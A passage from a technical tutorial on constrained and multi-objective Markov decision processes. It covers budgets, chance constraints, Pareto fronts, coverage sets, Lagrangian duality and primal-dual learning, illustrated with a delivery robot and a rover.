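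For discounted returns, a planner can again add the running total to the state, but the total is a continuous number. Another method, which appears to need less computation, instead records a risk level between 0 and 1 that determines how large a fraction of the worst continuations still matters. Chow and colleagues proposed this method in 2015, and many later methods built on it until Hau and colleagues published counterexamples in 2023. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to the way the method evaluates a policy. It can choose risk levels state by state that no consistent assignment over whole runs would allow, and as a result it can overestimate the worst returns. They also construct an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every initial risk level. They advise training a separate policy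 for each risk level that matters.

A stricter limit requires the total cost of a run to stay within the budget with probability 1. An *anytime* constraint requires the cost so far to stay within the budget at every step, also with probability 1. The two are equivalent if costs are never negative, because the cost so far then never falls. They differ when a later step can undo a cost. For example, a route with a charging stop may meet the limit on total energy use even though the car's battery would run out before the stop. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that finding even an approximately optimal policy under anytime constraints is NP-hard in general, but gives polynomial-time methods if the policy may exceed the budget slightly and no single cost is too large. McMahan's algorithm for near-optimal deterministic policies also handles both kinds of limit, under its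 assumptions about the rewards.

Besides the computational objection, a limit on every run can be too strict. Křetínský and Meggendorfer consider worst-case analysis typically too pessimistic for random systems. If the robot's short route had one chance in a billion of causing 100 units of damage, a limit of 50 on every run would forbid that route. If the long route carried such a chance too, no policy would satisfy the limit.

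Sometimes the order of events matters more than their total. In a nuclear plant with three reactors, one reactor's failure may be far worse while the operators depend on the other two. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for conditions such as "this holds until that happens". *Path-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) adds such conditions to an MDP as constraints. In its example, the probability that one reactor fails within a given time while two others are working must stay below $10^{-9}$. Without these constraints, designers would compute a policy, check it against the conditions, alter the MDP and start again. The method solves a convergent sequence of linear programs, because the objective is discounted but the probabilities are not.

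*Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (El Chamie and Açıkmeşe, 2015) limits the probability of being in each state at each step. This could keep the number of rescue vehicles in a dangerous area low at all times, whereas a limit on the discounted total would allow a brief crowd. Limits on state probabilities link the choices in different states, so the planner can no longer work backwards one state at a time. The paper's algorithm finds a feasible policy and a lower bound on its reward, but does not guarantee that the policy is optimal.

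### A budget set before the storm

An expected cost also depends on when it is computed. Suppose a storm comes with probability 0.5, and a risky action during the storm costs 0.1. Nothing else has a cost, there is no discounting, and the budget is 0.05.

Before the weather is known, always taking the risky action in a storm has an expected cost of $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, which is within the budget of 0.05, so the policy is feasible. If we apply the same budget after the storm has come, taking the action with probability $q$ has an expected cost of $0.1q$, so $q$ can be at most 0.5. The limit is stricter because the possibility of calm weather no longer lowers the average.

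The effect grows as the storm becomes rarer. If storms had a probability of 0.01, a budget of 0.05 set at the start would permit an action with a cost of 5 in every storm. A CMDP can therefore be most permissive in the rare emergencies that the designer wanted a safety limit for.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover with the same problem. The rover must pass through tunnel A or tunnel B, and cannot see for certain whether A is rocky. In a simplified version, the budget is 5 units of expected wheel damage. Choosing A has an expected reward of 12 and an expected cost of 5, while committing to B at the start has a reward of 10 and the same cost, so the optimal policy chooses A. In half of all runs, however, the rover then detects a sign of rocks, and the expected cost of continuing rises to 8. It continues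 anyway, although it could still switch to B and keep the expected cost within 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

Letting the rover plan again after the warning only partly solves the problem. The rover would then switch to tunnel B, but it would earn less overall than if it had committed to B from the start. In its first plan, it chose A on the assumption that it would ignore the warning.

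In an ordinary MDP, an optimal policy is also optimal from every state it can reach. Haviv showed in 1996 that this property, called Bellman's principle, can fail under constraints. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces his example, in which the expected long-run fraction of time in bad states must not exceed 0.125. With probability 0.5, the process enters a part of the system where this fraction is 0.2 and there is nothing to decide. Otherwise it reaches a state $y$ with two actions. Action $a$ earns \$10 a step, and action $b$ earns \$20 a step with a bad fraction of 0.1.

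Averaged over the possible outcomes from the start, choosing $b$ gives $0.5 \times (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15$, which exceeds the limit, so the policy must choose $a$. Someone who started in $y$ would choose $b$, because 0.1 is within the limit. In Haviv's example, the decision maker in $y$ therefore gives up \$10 a step to compensate for a worse outcome that did not happen. The limit is too tight in $y$ because it also counts that worse outcome, whereas in the storm it was too loose because it also counted better ones.

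### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

The usual fix is to include the remaining budget in the state, so that a policy can depend on it. The robot that started with a damage budget of 4 and had 3.33 left the next day used this method. But "remaining budget" has at least two meanings, and they lead to different behaviour in the storm.

Chong and colleagues keep the original policy and calculate the limit that would make it optimal later on. In Haviv's example, the branch without a decision exceeds the limit by 0.075. Since both branches are equally likely, the limit in $y$ falls by 0.075, to 0.05, which makes action $a$ optimal again. In the storm example, the calm branch leaves its 0.05 unused, so the limit in the storm rises to 0.1. This restores a form of Bellman's principle, but the agent behaves as before, taking the risky action in every storm. Chong and colleagues accept that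 one could fairly object to a limit that depends on events already known not to have happened.

Ho and colleagues subtract only the expected cost of the actions taken so far. If the remaining budget is $d_t$ and the next action has expected cost $c_t$, the budget for the following step is

$$d_{t+1} = \frac{d_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

and the expected future cost must fit the remaining budget after every possible history. Unused budget from other branches does not carry over. In the storm, the budget is still 0.05. A coin toss between acting and waiting would fit it beforehand, but if the coin selects the risky action, the agent spends 0.1 and the next budget is negative. This rule therefore forbids the action altogether. Depending on the rule, then, a budget of 0.05 permits the risky action always, half the time or never.

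Each action that a randomised policy could select must itself fit the budget, so randomising brings no advantage. Ho and colleagues prove that an optimal deterministic policy exists whenever at least one policy satisfies the constraints. This removes the accountability problem of randomised policies, but the deterministic policy depends on its history. The rover can still damage its wheels when a tunnel that looked safe turns out to be rocky.

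Haviv proposed requiring the limit to hold in every run. In his example, this leaves no feasible policy, because half of all runs enter the branch with a bad fraction of 0.2 whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues suggest applying constraints only to the consequences of decisions. In $y$, the agent would then ignore the branch it can no longer enter, and may choose $b$. This is sensible for the example, but in a larger problem somebody would have to decide which consequences belong to which decision.

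*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019) lets the policy choose the next step's budget together with each action. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a remaining budget to learn from recorded data. It keeps an action available only if the lowest achievable future cost after that action fits the budget, and it identifies the combinations of state and budget that leave at least one action available. Both methods must handle a continuous budget in addition to the original state, or a vector of budgets if there are several costs.

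### Safety while learning

So far the planner has known the model and could check a policy before using it. A reinforcement learning agent does not know the transition probabilities and learns by trying actions. *SAMBA* (Cowen-Rivers, Moens and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes methods that aim for safety during learning from those that aim for a safe policy at the end. A CMDP describes only the second aim, unless the designer also applies its constraints to every policy the agent tries. Otherwise, an agent could destroy fifty robots in training and still return a policy that meets the budget.

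Safety during learning generally requires some knowledge in advance. According to Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, most methods need an initial policy that is already safe, together with assumptions about how smoothly or predictably the system behaves. Their own method does not assume a safe initial policy. It builds a statistical model from early trials, plans in that model under a CVaR limit, and steers exploration toward situations close to those already seen. In simulations of three physical systems, they report orders of magnitude fewer violations than the leading methods of the time. The method does not rule out violations, however, and on a physical robot even the first may be serious.

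*Saute RL* (2022) puts the remaining budget in the state to satisfy the constraint with probability 1, and a single trained policy can serve many budgets. According to the paper, however, the method does not address violations during training, and a limit with probability 1 is too restrictive for some uses. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), adjusts the initial budget automatically as training proceeds, which can reduce violations during training.

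Rare accidents are especially hard to learn about. Suppose an action causes 100 units of damage with probability 0.01 and otherwise none. An agent that tries it 100 times has a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of seeing no damage. It would then estimate an expected cost of 0, although the true value is 1, and might adopt a policy that exceeds its cost budget.

Guarantees have to rule this out by assumption. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes work by Castellano and colleagues on learning the smallest damage budget that a task requires. Their guarantee assumes that every possible transition or damage event has at least some minimum probability. It also assumes that the agent can sample outcomes from a *generative model*, in effect a simulator, and so learn about damage without causing any. Learning from recorded data, as in *Beyond Hard Constraints*,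 likewise avoids new accidents, but the record also lacks events that have not yet occurred.

### When expected cost is a good measure

There is a strong practical case for limiting expected cost, because the planner can use the linear program and does not have to track the cost so far. The stricter limits multiply the number of states or make the problem NP-hard or worse, so a designer who insists on them may have to simplify the model of the task. Enforcing a tail limit exactly in a crude model could easily protect people less than limiting expected cost in a detailed one.

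A CMDP can also limit the probability of a single irreversible event, such as a crash. The designer gives a crash a cost of 1 and then sends the system to a cost-free state it never leaves. Without discounting, the expected cost is exactly the probability of a crash. The difficult chance constraints are those on totals that build up over time, such as fuel use or wear.

Discounting weakens this device. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a crash on day 30 counts only about 4% as much as a crash on day 0, so a policy could stay within the budget by postponing its crashes. If the process actually has a 10% chance of stopping after each day, the discounted figure is the probability of a crash before it stops. But a discount factor that only expresses a preference for earlier rewards is a poor weight for crashes.

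When costs add up over many runs, the average is often what matters. The earlier policy, which costs 100 units with probability 0.01, has a mean cost of 1 per run and a standard deviation of about 10. Over 10,000 independent runs, the average cost per run will lie between 0.8 and 1.2 about 95% of the time. A delivery company that pays for broken parcels can budget for that average, and it would waste money by setting a limit for every parcel.

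This defence holds only if the runs are independent and somebody can absorb the occasional large loss. If the damage comes from a single storm that hits all 10,000 robots at once, the expected cost per robot is still 1, but the company pays nothing with probability 0.99 and a million units with probability 0.01.

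## Multi-objective Markov decision processes: one value for each objective

A CMDP requires the designer to fix every budget before planning starts. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, consider this the major limitation of CMDPs. The robot's owner, for example, may not know whether 4 units of damage is a sensible limit until she has seen how much reward a limit of 3 or 5 would bring. A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) lets her see the possible trade-offs before she chooses. It is an MDP whose reward is a vector with one component per objective. White analysed discounted MOMDPs in 1982.

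If $\mathbf{r}(s,a)$ is the reward vector for action $a$ in state $s$, the value of a policy is also a vector:

$$\mathbf{V}^\pi(\mu) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{r}(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,\mathbf{r}(s,a)$$

where $x$ is the policy's occupancy measure. Formally, a cost enters as a negative reward, so that more is better in every component. For the robot we will keep writing (reward, damage), where less damage is better, so "always short" still has the vector (100, 10) and "always long" has (60, 0).

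One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto set* consists of the policies that no other policy dominates, and their value vectors form the *Pareto front*. Neither "always short" nor "always long" dominates the other, because one earns more and the other causes less damage.

Dominance removes a policy only if another policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. "Always short" causes the most damage possible, yet it belongs to the Pareto set because no other policy earns as much reward. An MOMDP therefore does not ensure safety by itself, and safety depends on who chooses a policy from the set. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) points out that constraints are stricter, since a policy that breaks one ranks below every policy that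 meets them all, however much reward it earns.

### When a planner should return several policies

Turning a value vector into a single number is called *scalarisation*, and we call the number the policy's *utility*. The most common scalarisation is a weighted sum, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^\pi(\mu)$, with a non-negative weight for each objective. A planner who knows the weights can apply them to the daily rewards, because a weighted sum of expected totals equals the expected total of the weighted sums. The problem is then an ordinary MDP, and the planner needs to find only one optimal policy.

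Roijers and colleagues describe three situations in which this conversion is impossible or unhelpful. Their example is a transport authority that wants short journeys and little pollution. If the authority has to buy pollution credits at a price that changes daily, the weights are unknown during planning, and computing a new plan for the whole network every morning may take too long. The planner can instead prepare a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every price, and the authority can pick from it each day.

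Sometimes nobody can state the weights. A new train line might shorten journeys but block a beautiful view, and the members of a committee may disagree about how much the view matters. Here too the planner prepares a set of policies, and the committee chooses from it. One could estimate the view's monetary value from house prices, but Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between actual alternatives.

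In the remaining case, the utility is known but is not a weighted sum. The planner needs only one policy, but the standard methods may not find it. Suppose the utility is the smaller of two totals, and a policy collects (0, 3) on one day and (3, 0) on the next. Ignoring discounting, the total is (3, 3), which has a utility of 3. But the smaller component is 0 on each day, so adding the daily utilities gives 0. The Bellman equation depends on adding daily amounts, so it does not work for this utility.

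People can choose sensibly from a set of policies only if they understand the policies' values. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, designed a planner that explains an indoor robot's route by comparing it with undominated alternatives. For example, it might report that it rejected a route 5 minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would have been 0.4 higher. Intrusiveness, another objective, has no standard unit, so an expected total would mean little to users, and the planner instead reports how many locations on the route fall into categories such as "somewhat intrusive". In an experiment, the explanations significantly improved people's ability to judge whether the robot's choice suited a user's preferences.

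### A route that no weighted sum selects

Suppose the robot can also take a middle route, with a reward of 7 and an average damage of 0.5 per day. "Always middle" has the value vector (70, 5). The last three columns of the table show the utility of each policy when every unit of damage subtracts 1, 4 or 8 from the reward.

| Policy | Reward | Damage | Damage weight 1 | Damage weight 4 | Damage weight 8 |
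|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 100 | 10 | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| Always middle | 70 | 5 | 65 | 50 | 30 |
| Always long | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

None of these three policies dominates another, but "always middle" never has the highest utility. For a damage weight of $p$, "always short" beats it when $100 - 10p > 70 - 5p$, which means $p < 6$. "Always long" beats it when $60 > 70 - 5p$, which means $p > 2$. Every weight satisfies at least one of these conditions.

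A designer who only tried different weights would therefore never find the middle route. Yet "always middle" is the best policy if the robot must keep to one fixed route and may cause at most 5 units of damage. Sukkerd and colleagues built a planner that can find such policies by setting an upper limit on one cost and solving the resulting CMDP for a deterministic policy. They excluded randomised policies because these are harder to describe and less suitable for a journey that the robot makes only once.

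If randomisation is allowed, a half-and-half mixture of "always short" and "always long" has the vector (80, 5), which dominates the vector (70, 5) of "always middle". A policy without randomisation can also dominate it. Alternating between the long and short routes, starting with the long one, gives a reward of about 78.9 and damage of about 4.74. "Always middle" therefore belongs to the Pareto set of the deterministic stationary policies, but not to the Pareto set of all policies.

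White had already found that a policy that changes its actions over time can dominate such a policy. Roijers and colleagues give a version of his example in which three actions bring rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two actions, starting with (3, 0), dominates always taking the third when the discount factor is above 0.5. At lower discount factors, too much of the total comes from the first step, and the second objective gets less than it would from always taking (1, 1).

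A *convex coverage set* contains at least one optimal policy for every choice of weights. For the robot, "always short" and "always long" are enough. At a damage weight of exactly 4, every mixture of the two is also optimal, but the set can leave mixtures out because they do no better than the pure policies.

Roijers and colleagues conclude that a planner needs the Pareto set only when it must offer several deterministic policies and the utility might not be a weighted sum. Otherwise the coverage set is enough. If utility is a weighted sum, the coverage set contains an optimal policy by definition. If users accept randomised policies, mixtures of its policies can produce every vector on the Pareto front.

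Some mixtures of actions, though, are worse on every objective than a single action. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which a system should reach two target states with high probability. One action reaches them with probabilities (0.6, 0), another with (0, 0.8), and a compromise action with (0.5, 0.5). Choosing between the first two with a fair coin gives (0.3, 0.4), which is worse on both objectives than the compromise. The useful mixtures combine the compromise with one of the other two actions.

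Whether mixtures are acceptable depends on the application. Roijers and colleagues say that tossing a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives*, mention electronic circuits with no source of randomness. When mixtures are unacceptable, a planner that computes only the coverage set may miss the best policy.

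Comparing policies objective by objective can also limit the harm from badly chosen weights. The method of Satija and colleagues maximises the user's weighted sum over policies that do at least as well as an existing policy on every objective. If the robot's existing policy is "always middle" and the user carelessly gives damage a weight of 0, an ordinary planner would choose "always short". This method would keep damage at 5 or less, so the best permitted policy is the mixture with the vector (80, 5). Because the method works from recorded data, its guarantee holds only with high probability and up to a small error. The guarantee is also relative to the old policy, so if that policy was dangerous, the new one may be equally dangerous.

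### The polytope of value vectors

Mixtures can replace the middle route because the set of all value vectors is a polytope. The occupancy measures of all policies in one model form a polytope, and a value vector is a linear function of the occupancy measure. A linear function maps a polytope to another polytope. This argument requires all objectives to share one model. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that deterministic policies can achieve every corner of the polytope of value vectors and that the Pareto front lies on its boundary.

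With three routes, the polytope is a triangle with corners (100, 10), (70, 5) and (60, 0). The Pareto front is the edge from (100, 10) to (60, 0). The corner for "always middle", (70, 5), is not on the front because its reward is too low for the amount of damage.

Because the set of value vectors has no dents, every point on the front is optimal for some choice of weights. The middle route, which no weights select, is therefore not on the front. It seemed undominated at first only because we compared it with two isolated points rather than with the whole edge between them. (Chatterjee and colleagues describe the set of Pareto-optimal points as convex, but this is true of the set of all achievable vectors. The front itself can bend, as it does at the compromise action in the example of Etessami and colleagues.)

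A planner can also use the polytope to describe the front exactly. Even with two objectives, the front can contain infinitely many vectors, but it has finitely many corners, and the planner can recover the other vectors by mixing the policies that reach the corners. As in a CMDP, the planner can ignore policies with memory, because randomised stationary policies reach every vector on the front.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies long-run average costs instead of discounted totals. It relates neighbouring corners of the polytope of occupancy measures to deterministic policies that differ in a single state. A planner that has found a policy at one corner of the front can therefore look for the next corner among the policies that differ from that one in a single state. With 5,000 states and 10 actions, there are only 45,000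 such policies, out of $10^{5000}$ deterministic stationary policies.

Long-run averages need a careful definition, however. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, the system can stay in either of two states. One state gives the first objective a reward of 1 each day and the second objective 0, and the other state does the reverse. Under any stationary policy, the two averages add up to 1. Now suppose a policy stays in one state until the average for the objective rewarded there is close to 1, then stays in the other for much longer until the other average is close to 1, and keeps alternating, with ever longer stays. Each running average repeatedly comes close to 1. If "long-run average" means the highest level to which the running average keeps returning, this policy scores (1, 1), even though the two averages are never high at the same time. Discounted totals do not have this problem.

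### An algorithm for the coverage set

*Convex hull value iteration*, which Barrett and Narayanan proposed in 2008, extends ordinary value iteration to several objectives. Instead of one number per state, the planner stores a set of value vectors. Each round has three steps:

1. For each action, the planner takes the action's reward vector and adds $\gamma$ times each vector stored for the next state. If several next states are possible, it forms every combination of one vector per next state, weighted by the transition probabilities.
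2. It collects the results for all actions available in the state.
3. It discards every vector that it does not need for any choice of weights.

For the robot with three routes, the planner can start with the single vector (0, 0). The first round produces (10, 1), (7, 0.5) and (6, 0), and the planner discards (7, 0.5) because no weights select it. The next round combines the three actions with the two remaining vectors. Of the six results, the planner needs to keep only $(10 + 0.9 \times 10,\ 1 + 0.9 \times 1) = (19, 1.9)$ and $(6 + 0.9 \times 6,\ 0) = (11.4, 0)$. Taking the short route and then the long one gives (15.4, 1), which lies on the line between these two, so the planner can discard it as well. As the rounds continue, the two stored vectors approach (100, 10) and (60, 0), the values of "always short" and "always long".

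White's 1982 algorithm looks for the Pareto set of deterministic policies, including time-dependent ones. It has the same structure as convex hull value iteration but discards a vector only if another one dominates it. For the robot, it would keep 3 vectors after one round, 8 after two and 19 after three, while convex hull value iteration keeps 2 after every round. White observed that an acceptable approximation need not take very many rounds, but Roijers and colleagues still consider the method feasible only for small problems.

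Another approach, suggested by White and Kim in 1980, treats the weights as probabilities, as if only one objective counted and the planner would never find out which. If reward counts with probability 0.7 and avoiding damage with probability 0.3, the best policy is the one that is optimal for weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The problem then becomes a partially observable MDP, in which part of the state is hidden, and existing algorithms for such problems can solve it for all probabilities at once. This is exact when there is a fixed last day. Roijers and colleagues warn that it can be inefficient, because general algorithms do not exploit the fact that observations provide no information about which objective counts.

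### Complexity

A user may set a minimum for every objective and ask whether any policy reaches all of them. Chatterjee and colleagues answer this in polynomial time by adding one inequality per objective to the linear program over occupancy measures. This amounts to checking whether a CMDP has a feasible policy. The problem is NP-complete if only deterministic stationary policies are allowed.

Their proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target. The process passes through one state for each number. In each state, one action adds the number to objective A and the other adds it to objective B. The proof leaves out discounting for clarity, but one can rescale the rewards to include it. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8, the values of the two objectives always add up to 16. A deterministic policy can reach (11, 5) by giving 3 and 8 to objective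 A, but not (10, 6), because no selection of these numbers adds up to 10. A randomised policy can reach (10, 6) by giving each number to objective A with probability 0.625.

The Pareto set of deterministic policies can become very large in the same construction. With the numbers 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $2^{19}$, every deterministic policy divides the total differently, and none dominates another because the total is fixed. A problem with about twenty states then has over a million undominated vectors. The coverage set needs only two policies, one that assigns all the numbers to objective A and one that assigns them all to objective B.

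Coverage sets can also be large. Etessami and colleagues construct problems with $n$ states and two objectives in which the front has $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ corners. This number grows faster than any polynomial in $n$, so no algorithm can list all the corners in polynomial time. The construction starts from a known result about road networks in which every road has two quantities to minimize, such as time and tolls. In some of these networks, very many routes are optimal for some weighting of the two quantities. Etessami and colleagues turn each road into an action so that lower totals mean higher probabilities of reaching two target states.

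Approximation avoids this difficulty. Chatterjee and colleagues show that a planner can compute a list of policies that includes, for every achievable vector, one that comes within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of it. The computation takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and in $1/\varepsilon$. Etessami and colleagues prove a similar result for the probabilities of satisfying temporal logic conditions, where policies may need memory as well as randomisation.

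The list can be short because each entry can be a fixed percentage above the last. Suppose that two objectives have values between 1 and 1,000 and that a factor of 1.1 is close enough. The planner can set a minimum of 1 for objective A, then 1.1, then 1.21 and so on, which makes 73 levels. At each level it solves a CMDP that maximises objective B. For any achievable vector, one of these 73 policies does at least as well on objective B and falls short on objective A by a factor of at most 1.1. With three objectives, the planner must set minimums for two of them, which requires up to $73^2 = 5{,}329$ CMDPs. Chatterjee and colleagues also give a computing time that is exponential in the number of objectives. The approach therefore suits a problem with three objectives, such as reward, damage and fuel, much better than one with fifteen safety measures.

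### Utility of expected returns and expected utility of returns

A value vector contains expected totals, so applying a utility function to it means averaging over runs first. One could also compute the utility of each run and average afterwards. If $\mathbf{G}$ is the vector of returns in a single run and $f$ is the utility function, the two criteria are

$$f\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[f(\mathbf{G})\big]$$

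The utility of the expected returns equals the expected utility when $f$ is a weighted sum, but for other functions the two can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose utility is again the smaller component, and compare a certain outcome of (4, 4), whose utility is 4 by either measure, with a fair gamble between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The gamble's expected returns are (5, 5), so the utility of its expected returns is 5, higher than that of the certain outcome. But every run of the gamble leaves one objective at 0, so its expected utility is 0.

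For safety, the choice depends on whether good runs can make up for bad ones. If the components measure protection of a patient's heart and kidneys, the gamble leaves one organ unprotected in every patient, so expected utility is the better criterion. If they measure deliveries to two cities over thousands of independent runs, each city receives about 5 per run on average, so the utility of expected returns describes the result well. Expected utility can also express chance constraints. If a run has a utility of 1 when its damage stays within the budget and 0 otherwise, expected utility is the probability of staying within the budget.

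Maximizing expected utility can make planning harder because the best action may depend on what has already happened in the run. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent reaches a state with accumulated rewards of either (5, 0) or (3, 3), and can then add (4, 4) or (0, 5). Utility is the smaller component of the total reward. The table assumes that both histories are equally likely and ignores further discounting.

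| Choice in the final state | Expected returns | Utility of expected returns | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (4, 4) | (8, 5.5) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Always (0, 5) | (4, 6.5) | 4 | 4 |
| Fair coin toss | (6, 6) | 6 | 4.75 |
| (0, 5) after (5, 0), and (4, 4) after (3, 3) | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 |

Under the utility of expected returns, the agent can ignore its history, because the coin toss does as well as the policy with memory. Under expected utility, the policy with memory achieves 6, and the best policy without memory achieves only 5.5. As with a chance constraint, the planner then has to add running totals to the state, here one for each objective. It also cannot compare policies by their value vectors, since the coin toss and the policy with memory have the same vector, (6, 6).

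## Replacing a constraint by a penalty, a weight or an order of priority

An ordinary MDP is easier to solve than a CMDP, so a designer may prefer to drop the budget and subtract a penalty from the reward for every unit of damage. She could also rank safety above reward. Each replacement gives the right policy in some problems and a badly wrong one in others.

### The Lagrangian

The *Lagrangian* of a CMDP moves each constraint into the objective at a price $\lambda_k \ge 0$ per unit of cost, called a *Lagrange multiplier*:

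$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^\pi(\mu) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k\big(d_k - V_{c_k}^\pi(\mu)\big)$$

The penalized objective subtracts $\lambda_k$ for each unit by which a policy exceeds budget $k$ and adds $\lambda_k$ for each unit left over. When the multipliers are fixed, the terms $\lambda_k d_k$ are the same for every policy, so the best policy is an optimal policy of the ordinary MDP with reward $r(s,a) - \sum_k \lambda_k c_k(s,a)$, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*.

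Let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. A feasible policy incurs no penalty, so its Lagrangian is at least as high as its reward. Every choice of multipliers therefore gives an upper bound $g(\lambda)$ on the best value of the CMDP. The *dual problem* is to find the multipliers that give the lowest bound. *Strong duality* means that this lowest bound equals the best value of the CMDP.

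For the robot with a damage budget of 4, let $x$ be the discounted count of short deliveries. The Lagrangian is

$$60 + 4x + \lambda(4 - x) = 60 + 4\lambda + (4-\lambda)\,x, \qquad 0 \le x \le 10$$

When $\lambda$ is below 4, the best choice is $x = 10$, and the bound is $100 - 6\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 4, the best choice is $x = 0$, and the bound is $60 + 4\lambda$. The two lines meet at $\lambda = 4$, where the bound is 76, the same value that the linear program gave.

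Textbooks usually prove strong duality under Slater's condition, which here requires a policy strictly within every budget. A finite CMDP is a linear program, so one feasible policy is enough for strong duality to hold. Altman (1998) shows that there is also no duality gap for problems with countably many states, under further conditions.

A policy strictly within budget is still useful, because it limits how high the price can be. If a policy $\hat\pi$ leaves part of a single budget $d$ unused, and $V^*$ is the best value of the CMDP, then every optimal multiplier satisfies

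$$\lambda^* \le \frac{V^* - V_r^{\hat\pi}(\mu)}{d - V_c^{\hat\pi}(\mu)}$$

The policy "always long" earns 60 and uses none of the budget of 4, so the multiplier is at most $(76-60)/4 = 4$. With a budget of 0, no policy satisfies the constraint strictly, and every multiplier of 4 or more solves the dual problem. If no policy is feasible, the bound keeps falling as the multiplier increases, and the dual problem has no solution.

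Strong duality also depends on allowing randomised policies. The best deterministic stationary policy within the budget earns 60, but the lowest bound is still 76, a gap of 16. Strong duality can also fail when reward and cost come from different models, because the argument for it uses one polytope of occupancy measures for both.

### Why no fixed penalty selects the best mixture

Suppose the designer knows that the right penalty weight is 4. At that weight, "always short", "always long" and every mixture of them tie, so a solver could return any of them, including the policy that causes 10 units of damage.

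No other penalty does better, because the penalised problem is an ordinary MDP and so always has a deterministic stationary policy among its optimal ones. No penalty can therefore make a randomised policy the only optimal one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multiplier solves a CMDP.

The blog post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move with probability one third, every strategy does equally well on average. But an opponent who adapts can exploit every strategy except the uniform one. We can likewise treat the multiplier $\lambda$ as an opponent's move. "Always short" has a Lagrangian of $100 - 6\lambda$, which the opponent can lower without limit by raising $\lambda$. "Always long" has a Lagrangian of $60 + 4\lambda$, which the opponent can lower to 60 by setting $\lambda$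 to 0. The mixture with exactly 4 units of damage has a Lagrangian of 76 for every $\lambda$.

With one budget, a planner can use this to solve a CMDP as a series of ordinary MDPs. It tries a penalty per unit of cost, raises it if the optimal policy exceeds the budget and lowers it if the policy stays under. For the robot, trying 5, 2.5, 3.75 and 4.375 narrows the range to between 3.75 and 4.375. At the limiting penalty, the planner mixes a policy that exceeds the budget with one that stays under it, choosing the probabilities so that the average cost meets the budget. This step is needed because the penalty alone does not determine the probabilities.

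With a fixed penalty, a small change in the penalty or the reward can also reverse the robot's behavior. At a penalty of 3.99 the robot causes 10 units of damage, and at 4.01 it causes none. If the designer chooses 4.5 for safety and the reward for a short delivery later rises from 10 to 11, the short route earns $11 - 4.5 = 6.5$ after the penalty, and the robot switches from "always long" to "always short". With a budget of 4, the damage would have stayed at 4.

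The jumps may be smaller in a problem with thousands of states, where some deterministic policy may come close to using the whole budget. The designer would still have to search for a suitable penalty and repeat the search whenever rewards or transition probabilities change.

### Adjusting the price during learning

*Primal-dual* methods change the policy and the price together. The rule for the price that Kushwaha and colleagues give is

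$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\big(V_c^\pi(\mu) - d\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and the price never falls below 0. The price rises while the policy overspends and falls while it underspends.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, "always short" overspends by 6 and raises the price by 0.6, while "always long" underspends by 4 and lowers it by 0.4. If the robot switches to the best policy after every price change, then from a price of 3.7 it chooses short, long, short, long, long, and the price moves through 4.3, 3.9, 4.5 and 4.1 back to 3.7. This cycle repeats forever. The robot never adopts the optimal mixture, but it takes the short route in exactly 40% of the rounds, which is the probability the mixture gives that route.

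This happens because the price accumulates past overspending. After $T$ rounds, the average excess over the budget is at most the current price divided by $\alpha T$, which tends to 0 if the price stays bounded. Drawing one of the past policies at random therefore keeps the expected total within the budget, up to a small error. As in the earlier lotteries over fixed policies, some of the policies drawn still cause 10 units of damage. Storing every past policy can also be impractical, and averaging their action probabilities in each state does not always work instead, because it can change the expected totals.

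*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* instead proposes changing the price quickly and the policy slowly. According to the blog post, nearly all papers on learning in CMDPs with two different speeds do the opposite. When the policy changes faster than the price, it keeps jumping between extremes, as the robot's did. With the speeds reversed, the robot can settle. When the probability of the short route is above 0.4, the price soon climbs past 4 and makes that route less attractive, so the probability drifts down. Below 0.4, the price drops and the probability drifts up.

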